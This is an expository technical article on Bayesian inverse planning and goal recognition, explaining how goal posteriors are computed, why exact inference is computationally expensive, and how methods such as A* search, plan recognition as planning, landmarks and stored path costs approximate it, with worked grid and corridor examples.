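# The computational cost of inverse planning in large environments, and how it is approximated

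## Inferring an agent's goal by inverting a planner

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for working out an agent's goal from its actions. A planner takes a goal and a description of the world and returns actions that lead to the goal. Inverse planning works backwards from observed actions to the goal that would have made a planner choose them. The method comes from cognitive science. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed it in a 2005 conference paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, as an account of how adults and infants make sense of a moving figure. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related, but it recovers a reward function (a numerical score for states and actions), whereas inverse planning usually picks from a set of candidate goals.

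The method is useful because an observer who knows an agent's goal can predict its behavior in places where nobody has watched it. But it requires computing plans for every goal under consideration, and planning in a large environment is slow.

### States, costs and plans

A planner works on a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. In this model, the state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Actions move the world from one state to another, each at some cost, and a goal is a state, or a class of states, that the agent tries to bring about. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses mazes on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The state there consists of the positions of the walls, the goal objects and the agent. The agent can stand still or move to any of the eight neighboring squares unless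 a wall is in the way. Standing still or moving straight costs 1, moving diagonally costs √2, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal.

The same scheme fits activities with less predictable outcomes, such as golf, an example from the same paper. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot costs 1. The model has to give probabilities for where the ball will land, because difficult shots can miss their target.

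The cost-to-go of a state is the total cost of the lowest-cost route from that state to the goal. Value iteration is one standard way to compute it. The planner gives every state an initial estimate, then replaces each estimate with the lowest sum, over the available actions, of the action's cost and the estimate for the state it leads to. It repeats this until the estimates converge. Adding an action's cost to the cost-to-go of the state it leads to gives Q(s, a; g), the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the lowest-cost route to goal g. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy always picks an action with the lowest Q.

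### Action likelihoods and Bayes' rule

Real agents hesitate and wander. An observer who assumed optimal policies would have to strike a goal off the list after a single wasteful step, so inverse planning normally assumes a softer rule, the Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′; g))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. An action that costs one unit more than another is e^−β times as likely, so the parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors low-cost actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this form. Other papers, including *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), replace costs with values, which are negative costs, and drop the minus sign, which gives the same probabilities.

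Choosing β involves a trade-off that Baker and colleagues described in 2009: a high value fits shortest paths very well and noisy paths very poorly, while a low value fits most paths moderately and none closely. There is also a more basic complaint. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that the Boltzmann policy accounts only for low-level slips in choosing an action, whereas agents also plan too little, or make mistakes about the goal itself. The policy remains a common choice all the same, partly because it is so easy to combine with Bayes' rule:

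P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

The left-hand side is the goal posterior, the probability of goal g given the behavior so far. On the right, P(g) is the prior, the goal's probability before any observation, and each remaining factor is an action likelihood, which the Boltzmann policy gives. The two sides are proportional (∝), so the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total to make the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the next action does not depend on earlier actions, given the goal and the current state.

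The observer can keep a table of goals and their probabilities. After each action, it multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of that action under that goal, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) implements the rule this way, starting from equal priors. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* gives nearby goals a higher prior than distant ones.

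### An agent in a corridor

An agent stands in a corridor, five squares from object A at the left end and five squares from object B at the right end. It wants one of the two, with prior probability 0.5 each. It can step left or right, each step has a reward of −1, and β = 1.

If the goal is A, stepping left leaves four more steps, for a total of 5, and stepping right leaves six, for a total of 7. The path that starts to the left is two steps shorter, so the Boltzmann policy gives stepping left a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.881. If the goal is B, the totals are swapped and stepping left has a probability of only 0.119.

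Now the agent steps left. With equal priors the posterior for A is simply 0.881. It steps left again, the difference in cost is still two steps, and the posterior becomes

0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982

Each step toward A multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4, and a step back would cancel one step forward. The posterior depends partly on β, which is an assumption about the agent. With β = 0.5, the same two steps would give a posterior of 0.881, and with β = 2 it would exceed 0.999.

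### Predicting behavior in a new environment

The goal posterior becomes useful for prediction when the observer carries it into an environment w′ that differs from the one where the agent acted:

P(a′ | past actions, w′) = Σ P(a′ | s′, g, w′) × P(g | past actions)

The sum runs over the goals, and s′ is the agent's state in the new environment. For each goal, the observer plans in w′ and computes the action's probability under that plan. The observer then averages these probabilities, weighted by the goal posterior. This is the single-action version of a formula that Baker and colleagues gave for whole paths in 2005.

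Suppose the agent is back in the middle of the corridor. With the corridor open, the predicted probability of a step to the left is 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119 = 0.867. Now suppose we build a wall just in front of A, where the agent can see it, and open a side passage that leaves the corridor two squares to the right of the middle and winds round to A. The best route to A now begins with a step to the right.

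| Probability of a step to the left | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Averaged over the goal posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.867 |
| Wall in front of A | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The prediction has reversed only because the plan for A has changed. The observer has not seen the agent take another step, and the posterior for A is still 0.982. An observer who had only noted that this agent goes left would still predict left, into the wall. In the blocked corridor, walking right is equally probable under both goals, so seeing the agent do it tells the observer nothing about which object it wants. The probabilities differ again at the mouth of the side passage, where the agent has three options. Turning into the passage has a probability of 0.787 under A and 0.107 under B, which gives 0.775 when weighted by the posterior.

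Infants appear to make a similar inference. In experiments by the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, one group of infants watched a colored circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, these infants looked longer at the old curved path than at a straight one, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Infants who had watched the same curved path with no obstacle looked at both equally. Baker and colleagues built their 2005 model with these findings in mind, and their simulation reproduced the pattern qualitatively. When an obstacle stands in the way, the goal of reaching the object is enough to explain the curve, so the model predicts a straight path once the way is clear. When there is no obstacle, the model shifts toward a more complex goal, reaching the object by way of a particular point,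 so the curved path remains plausible.

### Predicting behavior without computing a plan

A direct behavior model learns to predict actions from past behavior without computing a plan for any goal. The best-known example is ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018).

ToMnet takes as input recordings of an agent's past episodes, the agent's path so far in the current episode, and the current state. One part of the network compresses the past episodes into a short list of numbers that characterizes the agent, and another part compresses the current path. A prediction network combines both with the current state and outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will end up consuming each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to occupy. The network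 is trained on many different agents and has to predict each one's behavior from a few recordings. Its weights come to encode what the agents have in common, so the list of numbers only has to capture what is specific to one agent. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn about a new case quickly.

In the experiment closest to the corridor, agents moved through 11-by-11 grids with randomly placed walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, received a small penalty for every move, and planned by value iteration. After observing one complete path by an agent in one maze, ToMnet predicted the agent's next action, final object and likely route in a different maze, and the predictions qualitatively matched the true behavior. The network did not have to output the agent's rewards, but when Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted its characterization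 of an agent to two numbers, they could identify the agent's preferred object from those numbers.

A direct behavior model can cope with some new environments. ToMnet handled mazes that were not in its training data, although they came from the same random generator as the training mazes, and the agents came from the same population. The network learned how walls affect an agent's path from thousands of examples, whereas an inverse planner computes this from the map. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) warns that deep-learning models may solve tasks of this kind by using shortcuts. It also argues that inverse planning has trouble outside settings with heavily restricted sets of hypotheses and actions.

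*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compared inverse planning with learned models on simulated pedestrians, using a map with 24 possible destinations. Given the whole path, inverse planning with a Boltzmann likelihood identified the destination in 93.1% of cases. The best learned model, a ToMnet-style network also trained on the agents' beliefs and preferences, did so in 55.6%. Given half the path, the network was slightly ahead, at 36.3% against 34.8%. Much of the gap on whole paths comes from the setup, because the simulated pedestrians took nearly shortest routes, as the inverse planner assumed. The map was also the same throughout, so the comparison tests goal inference but not how either method would predict behavior on a new map.

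### The conditions on the advantage

The case for inferring explicit goals is that a goal can stay the same when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that copying an expert's policy into an environment with different dynamics can fail, whereas planning there with the expert's reward would produce the desired behavior. This holds only under certain conditions, even with unlimited computation, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds when the observer can only plan approximately.

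One assumption is that the goal persists. The corridor calculation assumed a single fixed goal, as Baker and colleagues did in 2005. Suppose instead that after every step the agent has a 0.25 probability of redrawing its goal, with A and B equally likely. After the two steps to the left, the posterior for A falls only slightly, from 0.982 to 0.964. But if the agent then takes five more steps out of sight, the probability that it wants A drops to 0.61, and a plan for A is of little use as a prediction. The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues suggests that people allow for such changes. Participants watched figures move through mazes and judged their goals, and in two of the three experiments a model with changeable goals matched their judgments better than a model with one fixed goal. However, the experimenters designed some of the paths to include detours, so the result is not evidence of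 how often real agents change their goals.

The observed behavior must also be enough to narrow down the goal. Two steps to the left support "the agent wants A" and "the agent wants to be at the left end of the corridor" equally well. These hypotheses predict the same behavior while A stays where it is, but opposite behavior if A moves to the other end, and only the prior can favor one over the other. Lazzati and Metelli stress that this ambiguity is general in inverse reinforcement learning, because even complete knowledge of an agent's policy leaves a whole set of rewards that fit it, and these can lead to different behavior in a new environment.

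Finally, the observer needs a model of the new environment. The prediction for the blocked corridor depended on both the observer and the agent knowing about the wall and the side passage. Without the side passage on the map, the planner would have found no route to A. Even with a correct map, the formula requires a new plan for each goal in each new environment, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that planning is itself often intractable.

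## Why exact inference means solving many planning problems

Bayes' rule itself is cheap. In the corridor the observer multiplied two probabilities by two likelihoods after every step, and with 20 goals there would be 20 such multiplications. The expensive part is the Q-values behind the likelihoods, because the observer needs a planner to compute them. Exact inference therefore costs roughly

environments × goals × planner runs per goal × cost of one run

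Whether the number of planner runs per goal grows with the number of observed steps depends on the planner. Some planners return the cost-to-go of every state at once, so a single run per goal covers everything the agent does in that environment, and each new step adds only a lookup. Others search for a route from one particular state, so the observer has to find the best route after each action the agent could have taken, at every step and for every goal. With 20 goals, 30 observed steps and 5 possible actions at each step, that makes 3,000 searches.

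### Value iteration and the cost of a sweep

Value iteration is a planner that computes the cost-to-go of every state. Each pass of updates through all the states is called a sweep, and the estimate for the goal stays at zero.

If A is the goal in the 11-square corridor and every estimate starts at zero, then after one sweep every square except A has an estimate of 1, because any step costs 1 and leads to a square whose estimate was zero. After two sweeps, the square next to A still has 1, which is correct, and all the squares beyond it have 2. Each sweep brings one more square to its correct value, and the far end of the corridor reaches its correct value of 10 after ten sweeps. The planner needs as many sweeps as there are steps on the best route from the most distant state. Many planners also discount later costs, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.9 per step of delay. Each sweep then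 shrinks the largest remaining error by at least that factor, so less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 sweeps.

A sweep evaluates every action in every state, and each evaluation counts as one update, so the number of updates per sweep is the number of states times the number of actions. The corridor needs about 20 updates per sweep, 200 per goal, and 400 for A and B together. Random outcomes add computation because each update must average over every possible next state. In the worst case, where any state can follow any other, the computation per sweep grows with the square of the number of states.

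Building the wall and opening the side passage changes the cost-to-go of nearly every square, so the planner has to start again. The observer could avoid this by making the walls part of the state and planning for every arrangement in advance. But with ten places that may or may not have a wall, the planner would have to cover 1,024 arrangements when only one is needed.

### A grid with twenty objects

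The same multiplication happens whenever an environment contains things that can change. A 10 by 10 grid might contain 20 objects with two states each, such as doors that are open or shut and lamps that are on or off. The agent's position alone gives 100 states. Each object doubles that number, because every arrangement of the other objects can occur with it in either state. The grid therefore has 100 × 2^20 states, or about 10^8.

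If the agent has five actions (four moves and one for operating an object) and 100 sweeps are enough, one goal takes 10^8 × 5 × 100 = 5 × 10^10 updates, and 20 goals take 10^12. If somebody moves a wall, inference on the new map takes another 10^12 updates.

| Two-state objects | States | Updates for 20 goals | Time at a billion updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10^6 | 0.001 seconds |
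| 10 | 10^5 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 20 | 10^8 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| 40 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 35 years |

Faster hardware provides only limited help. The 20 goals are independent, so 20 processors could work on them at once, but adding five more objects would more than cancel the speedup. Memory is also a constraint. At four bytes per estimate, the table for a single goal takes about 0.4 gigabytes with 20 objects and about 440 terabytes with 40. Objects that the agent can carry increase the number of states faster than doors do, because an object that can lie on any square multiplies the number by 100 instead of 2.

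Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, ran into this problem when they built a baseline for their method. The baseline used value iteration to compute a Boltzmann policy for each goal, in four environments that ranged from 125 states to about 10^30. Standard value iteration often failed to converge even after a million iterations, so they switched to a version that updates randomly chosen states and ran it for up to 250,000 iterations. In a maze of doors, keys and gems with roughly 10^5 states, that is only two or three visits per state, and the goal posterior stayed at one third for each of the three gems however far the agent walked.

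The posterior is flat in that maze because the only reward is at the goal, and value iteration spreads information about it backwards one state at a time. Until that information reaches the states where the agent is walking, all actions there look equally good under every goal, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior is the same as the prior. An observer who stops value iteration before then may have done most of the computation without learning anything about the agent's goal.

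### Why a better algorithm does not remove the problem

Other planners examine far fewer states than value iteration does, but complexity theory gives a reason to expect that every planner will be slow on some problems. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, a standard result that Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) cite in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. In classical planning, the initial state is known, each action has one certain outcome, and a goal is a set of facts to make true.

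PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other PSPACE problem can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a method that solves a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, and few computer scientists expect one.

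Value iteration takes time roughly proportional to the number of states, but it counts as slow because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. Twenty objects take about twenty lines to describe but produce a million arrangements. Sometimes the plan itself is exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, 20 disks need at least 1,048,575 moves.

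Inferring a goal runs into the same difficulty. Researchers in automated planning call this task goal recognition. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to translate it into planning, with two planning problems for each candidate goal. According to Gusmão and colleagues, goal recognition by this route is no easier than planning. Their block-stacking benchmark averages 20.3 candidate goals per problem, so inferring the goal from one sequence of observed actions means solving about 41 planning problems.

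### Agents with beliefs about the world and each other

So far the agent has known everything about the grid. Now suppose it does not know which doors are open until it sees them. Its best action then depends on its beliefs as well as its location, because a detour to look at a door can be worthwhile. The planner therefore has to plan over beliefs.

In the simplest case, each unseen object has a fixed probability of being open or on, and a single look reveals its state. The planner must then consider three possibilities for each object: the agent knows it is open (or on), knows it is shut (or off), or does not know. Twenty objects give 3^20 combinations instead of 2^20, so the number of states in the grid example grows from 10^8 to 3.5 × 10^11, more than 3,000 times as many. If observations can be wrong, or if the state of one door is evidence about another, a belief is a full probability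 distribution over arrangements, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The observer cannot see the agent's beliefs either, so it has to weigh combinations of a goal and a belief instead of goals alone.

When an agent's goal involves another agent, one planning problem is nested inside another. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) modeled how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance in getting up a hill or opening a box. A helper has to anticipate what the other agent will do, so the helper's planner needs the other agent's plan as an input.

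Suppose the second agent on the grid may have any of 20 goals, and the first may want to help or hinder it. That makes 40 hypotheses about the first agent. The state now includes both agents' positions, which multiplies the number of states by 100, so computing the 40 plans takes 2 × 10^14 updates, 200 times the earlier figure. This count excludes the 20 plans for the second agent and assumes that the first agent knows the second one's goal. If the first agent has to infer that goal by watching, the planner must simulate an observer doing inverse planning at each step of the first agent's plan.

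### When the goals themselves multiply

An agent may want several things at once. With 20 things it might or might not want, there are about a million combinations, and running a planner for each would require 5 × 10^16 updates on the grid.

Inferring combinations of goals is hard even when the computation needed for planning is ignored. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) ignores it by treating the probability of each action under each goal as part of the input. Under this assumption, the three models that Baker and colleagues tested in 2009 (a fixed goal, a changeable goal, and a goal with subgoals) are all tractable, meaning that inference takes polynomial time. But Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard when the agent can pursue any number of them simultaneously.

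An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from one of these problems, finding truth values that satisfy every clause in a logical formula. A clause is a statement such as "x is true or y is false". Blokpoel turned each variable into a goal that the agent has or lacks, and each clause into an action that the agent performs only if the clause is true. An observer who sees all the actions and finds a combination of goals that explains them has also solved the formula. A fast method for inferring multiple goals would therefore give a fast method for solving formulas, and nobody has found one in decades of trying.

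The proof concerns the general case, and restrictions can make the inference tractable. In 2010 Blokpoel concluded that it was enough for the agent to pursue only a few goals at a time. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) gave stricter conditions in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*. As Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) summarize them in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, the inference is tractable if each goal has few possible values (a value might be how hungry the agent is) and either there are few simultaneous goals or one explanation is much more probable than the rest. They report no single restriction that suffices, and limiting the number of observed actions does not help. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) studied a related problem in communication, where a listener has to infer what a speaker intends. They found that inference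 tractable when the most probable intention is fairly probable and the speaker has few other goals.

All these conditions assume that the action probabilities are already known. An observer who has to compute them still has to solve the planning problems, no matter how few goals the agent pursues.

### Sampling reward functions

In inverse reinforcement learning the space of possible reward functions is usually continuous, so no observer could try them all. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) instead samples reward functions using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of a space roughly in proportion to its probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes the procedure: start at a random reward function, generate a random neighbor, move to it according to a probabilistic rule, and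 repeat. The rule depends only on the ratio between the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions, so the observer never has to sum over the whole space.

But the ratio does require the likelihood of the observed actions under the new reward function, which requires new Q-values. Even a small change in one square's reward can alter the best route from squares far away, so the old Q-values no longer apply. The planner has to run for every neighbor the walk considers, including those it rejects. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this inner loop as the method's most important limitation.

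Neighboring reward functions tend to have similar solutions, so Ramachandran and Amir shortened the inner loop by starting each run from the previous policy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a few steps of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, are then typically enough. Suppose this cuts each run on the grid with 20 objects from 100 sweeps to the equivalent of 5. A walk of 10,000 steps would still take 2.5 × 10^13 updates, 25 times as many as exact inference over 20 goals.

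Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, argued that a few demonstrations cannot reveal the reward over the entire state space. They focused the inference on states similar to those the expert had visited. In their experiments, this method converged substantially faster and found solutions of the same quality.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them, which can take much less computation than going from rewards to Q-values. Computing Q-values from rewards takes many sweeps over the states. If Q stands for value instead of cost, the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so one pass is enough when the outcomes of actions are known. In discrete environments, the method scaled better than Ramachandran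 and Amir's algorithm. The saving doesn't extend to predicting what the agent will do in a different environment. Q-values are specific to one environment and only the reward carries over, so the observer still has to compute new Q-values from the reward.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

PSPACE-completeness means that no known algorithm is fast on every planning problem, but the problems that matter may still be easy. The figure of 10^12 updates applies to only one algorithm on one grid. If the agent is crossing an open room to switch on a lamp, a planner that searches outward from the agent can find the route after examining a few dozen states, without considering the other 19 objects. In the environment with about 10^30 states, the search-based method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues visited only about 13,000 of them on average.

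An observer can sometimes recognize a goal without producing a plan. Gusmão and colleagues used one such method, devised by Ramon Fraga Pereira and others, as their baseline. It relies on landmarks, which are actions that any agent with a given goal must take. Finding all of a goal's landmarks can be as hard as planning, but a polynomial-time approximation finds many of them. The method then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already passed. In four benchmark domains, this took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds per problem. The true goal was among the top-scoring candidates in 98.8% of cases when the method was given all the actions, and in 44.8% when it was given a tenth of them. Landmark scores can rank goals, but they don't give the likelihood of each action, so the observer still has to plan to predict what the agent will do next.

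Most forms of approximate Bayesian inference are in general as intractable as exact inference, as Kwisthout and van Rooij pointed out in 2013 in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. In their example, the best explanation is guessed by majority vote among random samples, and the number of samples needed for a given reliability can grow exponentially with the number of unobserved variables. A few samples are enough if those variables rarely change which explanation is best. They conclude that anyone who calls an approximation tractable should say what it approximates and under which conditions, and give evidence that the conditions hold.

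In some applications, exact inference is slow even with few candidates. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer what a person was trying to do from one to three demonstrations, so that a robot can do the same elsewhere. To score a single candidate intent exactly, they would have to solve many long planning problems in which the robot must also choose grasps and avoid collisions. They consider this intractable and use a substitute for the likelihood that takes less computation.

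### Planning again in a new environment

Predicting behavior on a new map costs less than the original inference, because the observer can leave out goals that have become improbable. Suppose the omitted goals have a total posterior of ε and the observer rescales the others to sum to 1. The full prediction for an action is

(1 − ε) × (prediction from the goals kept) + ε × (prediction from the goals omitted)

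Because the two predictions are probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so leaving out the second term and rescaling changes the result by at most ε. In the open corridor, where B had a posterior of 0.018, planning for A alone gives a probability of 0.881 for a step to the left, compared with 0.867 for the full calculation.

On the grid, suppose one goal has a posterior of 0.90, another has 0.07, and the other 18 share the remaining 0.03. The observer can then predict the probabilities of the agent's actions on a new map to within 0.03 by running the planner for only the top two goals instead of all 20. For 100 new maps, this takes 220 runs instead of 2,020, with 20 for the original inference and 200 for the predictions.

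Every map requires at least one planner run. Even an observer who is certain that the agent wants A does not know whether the agent will turn left or right until a planner has found the way to A on that map. Zandonati and colleagues keep only the best explanation of a demonstration, but their robot still plans from that explanation in every new scene.

An observer can save planner runs by averaging the sampled reward functions and planning once. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the average is a good choice for an apprentice that wants to perform well by the expert's standards. It can be a poor choice for predicting what the expert will do. If an agent stands three squares from object A and seven from object B, and is equally likely to want either one, the averaged reward makes both equally attractive, and a planner will send the agent to A. Under the posterior, the agent is equally likely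 to head for either object, and the observer has to plan for both rewards to make that prediction.

Leaving out improbable goals also becomes riskier when the observer keeps watching the agent in the new environment. The observer needs a plan for a goal to compute its likelihood, so the probability of an omitted goal cannot rise again, even if the agent changes its mind and walks straight toward it.

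## Running the planner less often and for less time

An observer can keep every goal, rather than dropping the improbable ones, and do less computation for each. The easiest way is to skip planning for states the agent never gets near.

### Searching only from the states the agent visits

Value iteration computes a cost-to-go for every state, but the action likelihoods depend only on the states the agent passes through and the states one action away from them. A* search is a planner that finds the lowest-cost route from one state to a goal. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. For each of these, it adds the cost of getting there to a heuristic, which is a quickly computed estimate of the remaining cost. It explores the state with the lowest total, adds that state's neighbors to the list, and repeats until the goal has the lowest total. If the heuristic never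 overestimates the remaining cost, the route it finds has the lowest possible cost.

On a grid without diagonal moves, a common heuristic is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a square and the goal. In an open room this estimate is exactly right, and A* can head straight for the goal, but walls make it wrong. In the blocked corridor, with A as the goal, A* first explores the squares to the left, because each has a total of 5, and looks to the right only after reaching the wall. In general, A* explores every state whose total is below the true cost of the cheapest route, so a poor heuristic brings back much of the work A* was meant to avoid.

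*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses A* to infer which of three trophies a game-show contestant is trying to reach. For every state the contestant visits and every action available there, A* finds the lowest cost of any plan that begins with that action. Because there are only three goals, the system can compute the goal posterior exactly. Across 18 scenarios, its posteriors had a correlation of 0.927 with people's average judgments.

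In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of a contestant, Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE both infer that she wants the bronze, because she has walked past the silver. If she can move in four directions from each square, interpreting her walk takes up to 48 searches (4 steps × 4 directions × 3 trophies). This is fast on an open floor, where each search is tiny, but it would be slow in an environment where one search takes several seconds.

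### Two plans per goal

Ramírez and Geffner's method, known as plan recognition as planning, replaces the searches for individual actions with two planner runs per goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains all the observed actions, O, in the right order. The other finds the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them. The likelihood depends on the difference between the two costs:

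Δ(g) = c(O, g) − c(not O, g)

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g)))

The second formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to a choice between two plans. If the observed actions fit into a cheap plan for the goal, Δ is low and the likelihood is high. With β = 1, Alice's four steps give these figures:

| Trophy | Cheapest plan with all four steps | Cheapest plan without all four | Δ | P(O \| g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
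| Gold | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Silver | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.119 |
| Bronze | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.881 |

Alice could reach the bronze without taking all four observed steps only by stepping aside and back again, which adds two steps. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.881 for bronze and 0.119 for silver. A prior like NIPE's, which favors nearby trophies, lowers the posterior for bronze to 0.82. The calculation takes six planner runs instead of 48 searches.

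Ordinary planners can't be told to include particular actions, so the observer has to rewrite the planning problem. Persiani and Hellström describe one way to do this in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. Each observed action gets an extra effect that sets a marker, and each marker can be set only after the one before it. The goal then includes the last marker, so any plan that reaches the goal must contain the observed actions in order. For the other plan, which must not contain that full sequence, Ramírez and Geffner require the last marker to remain unset. Other actions can come between the observed ones, so the method still works when the observer has missed part of the behavior. By contrast, an observer who multiplies action likelihoods needs to know the state before each action.

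*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) interprets the comparison as a test of whether the observed actions would have happened without the goal. In the open corridor, every route to A begins with a step to the left, so the likelihood of that step under A is 1. If there were two equally short routes to A and the agent took one of them, the likelihood would be 0.5. The goal explains the step less well in the second case, because the agent could have taken the other route without travelling any further.

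Ramírez and Geffner's two plans can both change whenever the agent acts, so the planner has to recompute both after every step. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) describes a variant called goal mirroring, in which the planner starts from the agent's current state. The observer adds the cost of the steps so far to the cost of the remaining plan, and compares the sum with the cost of the cheapest plan from the starting point. The plan from the starting point doesn't change, so the planner computes it only once per goal. For Alice, this takes 3 runs at the start and 3 after each step, or 15 in all, compared with 24 for Ramírez and Geffner's method.

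Goal mirroring divides the lowest possible cost of reaching a goal by the cost of the plan that includes the observations. The ratio is 1 for bronze, 0.6 for silver and 0.2 for gold, which is the same ranking as before. According to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), Vered and Kaminka found in 2017 that the ratio ranks goals much as Ramírez and Geffner's difference does. But the ratio is 1 for any step on a lowest-cost route, whether or not the agent had an equally good alternative, so it doesn't distinguish the two corridor cases.

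When actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner has to return a policy instead of a single plan. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) computes one policy per goal. This takes half as many planner runs as Ramírez and Geffner's method requires, but each run solves a harder kind of problem.

The observer can also use a faster planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan. Errors in the two costs then become errors in Δ. If the planner finds a five-step route to the silver trophy instead of the three-step one, Δ for silver becomes 0, its likelihood rises to 0.5, and its posterior triples from 0.12 to 0.36. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) reports that even these planners are too slow for most real-time uses, and describes computing plan costs in advance as a practical approach.

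### Landmarks and stored path costs

Landmark methods do most of their computation before the agent acts. They first find the actions that each goal requires. Then, as the agent acts, they score each goal by the share of its required actions that the agent has performed, which takes no further planning. Suppose the bronze trophy is behind a red door, the other two are behind a yellow one, and each door has a single key of its own color. To get the bronze trophy, Alice must pick up the red key, unlock the red door and take the trophy. If she picks up the red key, the bronze trophy has a score of 1/3 and the other two have scores of 0.

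Gusmão and colleagues explain that the computation grows with the product of the number of goals, landmarks per goal and observed actions. In their block-stacking problems, with about 20 goals, 16 landmarks per goal and 14.5 actions in a complete plan, that comes to about 4,700 comparisons. Across all four benchmark domains, the true goal was among the top-scoring goals in 59.4% of cases with 30% of the actions observed, 69.0% with half and 87.4% with 70%. Ties did little to inflate these figures, since the method returned only 1.1 to 1.3 goals per problem on average. With 10% of the actions, accuracy ranged from 86.7% in the domain with two candidate goals and short plans to 38.1% in the domain with the longest plans.

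Landmarks provide little information about movement through open space. When Alice walks four steps south across an open floor, all three trophies' scores stay at zero, because she could have taken a different route to each trophy and so has performed no landmark action. Some landmark methods count facts instead of actions, and they would do worse here. Every plan for silver includes standing on the silver trophy's square, so Alice raises silver's score if she crosses that square on her way past. The scores are also not probabilities, although *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) builds a probabilistic model from landmarks.

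Stored path costs suit movement better. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a method by Masters and Sardiña that uses only the first and last observed positions. In terms of costs-to-go, it amounts to

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(−β [cost from the last position to g − cost from the first position to g])

Alice's distance to the gold trophy grows from 2 to 6, while her distance to silver shrinks from 3 to 1 and her distance to bronze shrinks from 5 to 1. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posterior is 0.881 for bronze and 0.119 for silver. Making two plans per goal gives the same values to three decimal places. If a table holds the cost from every square to every goal, the observer can use two lookups per goal without running the planner. For 100 squares and 20 goals, the table has 2,000 entries.

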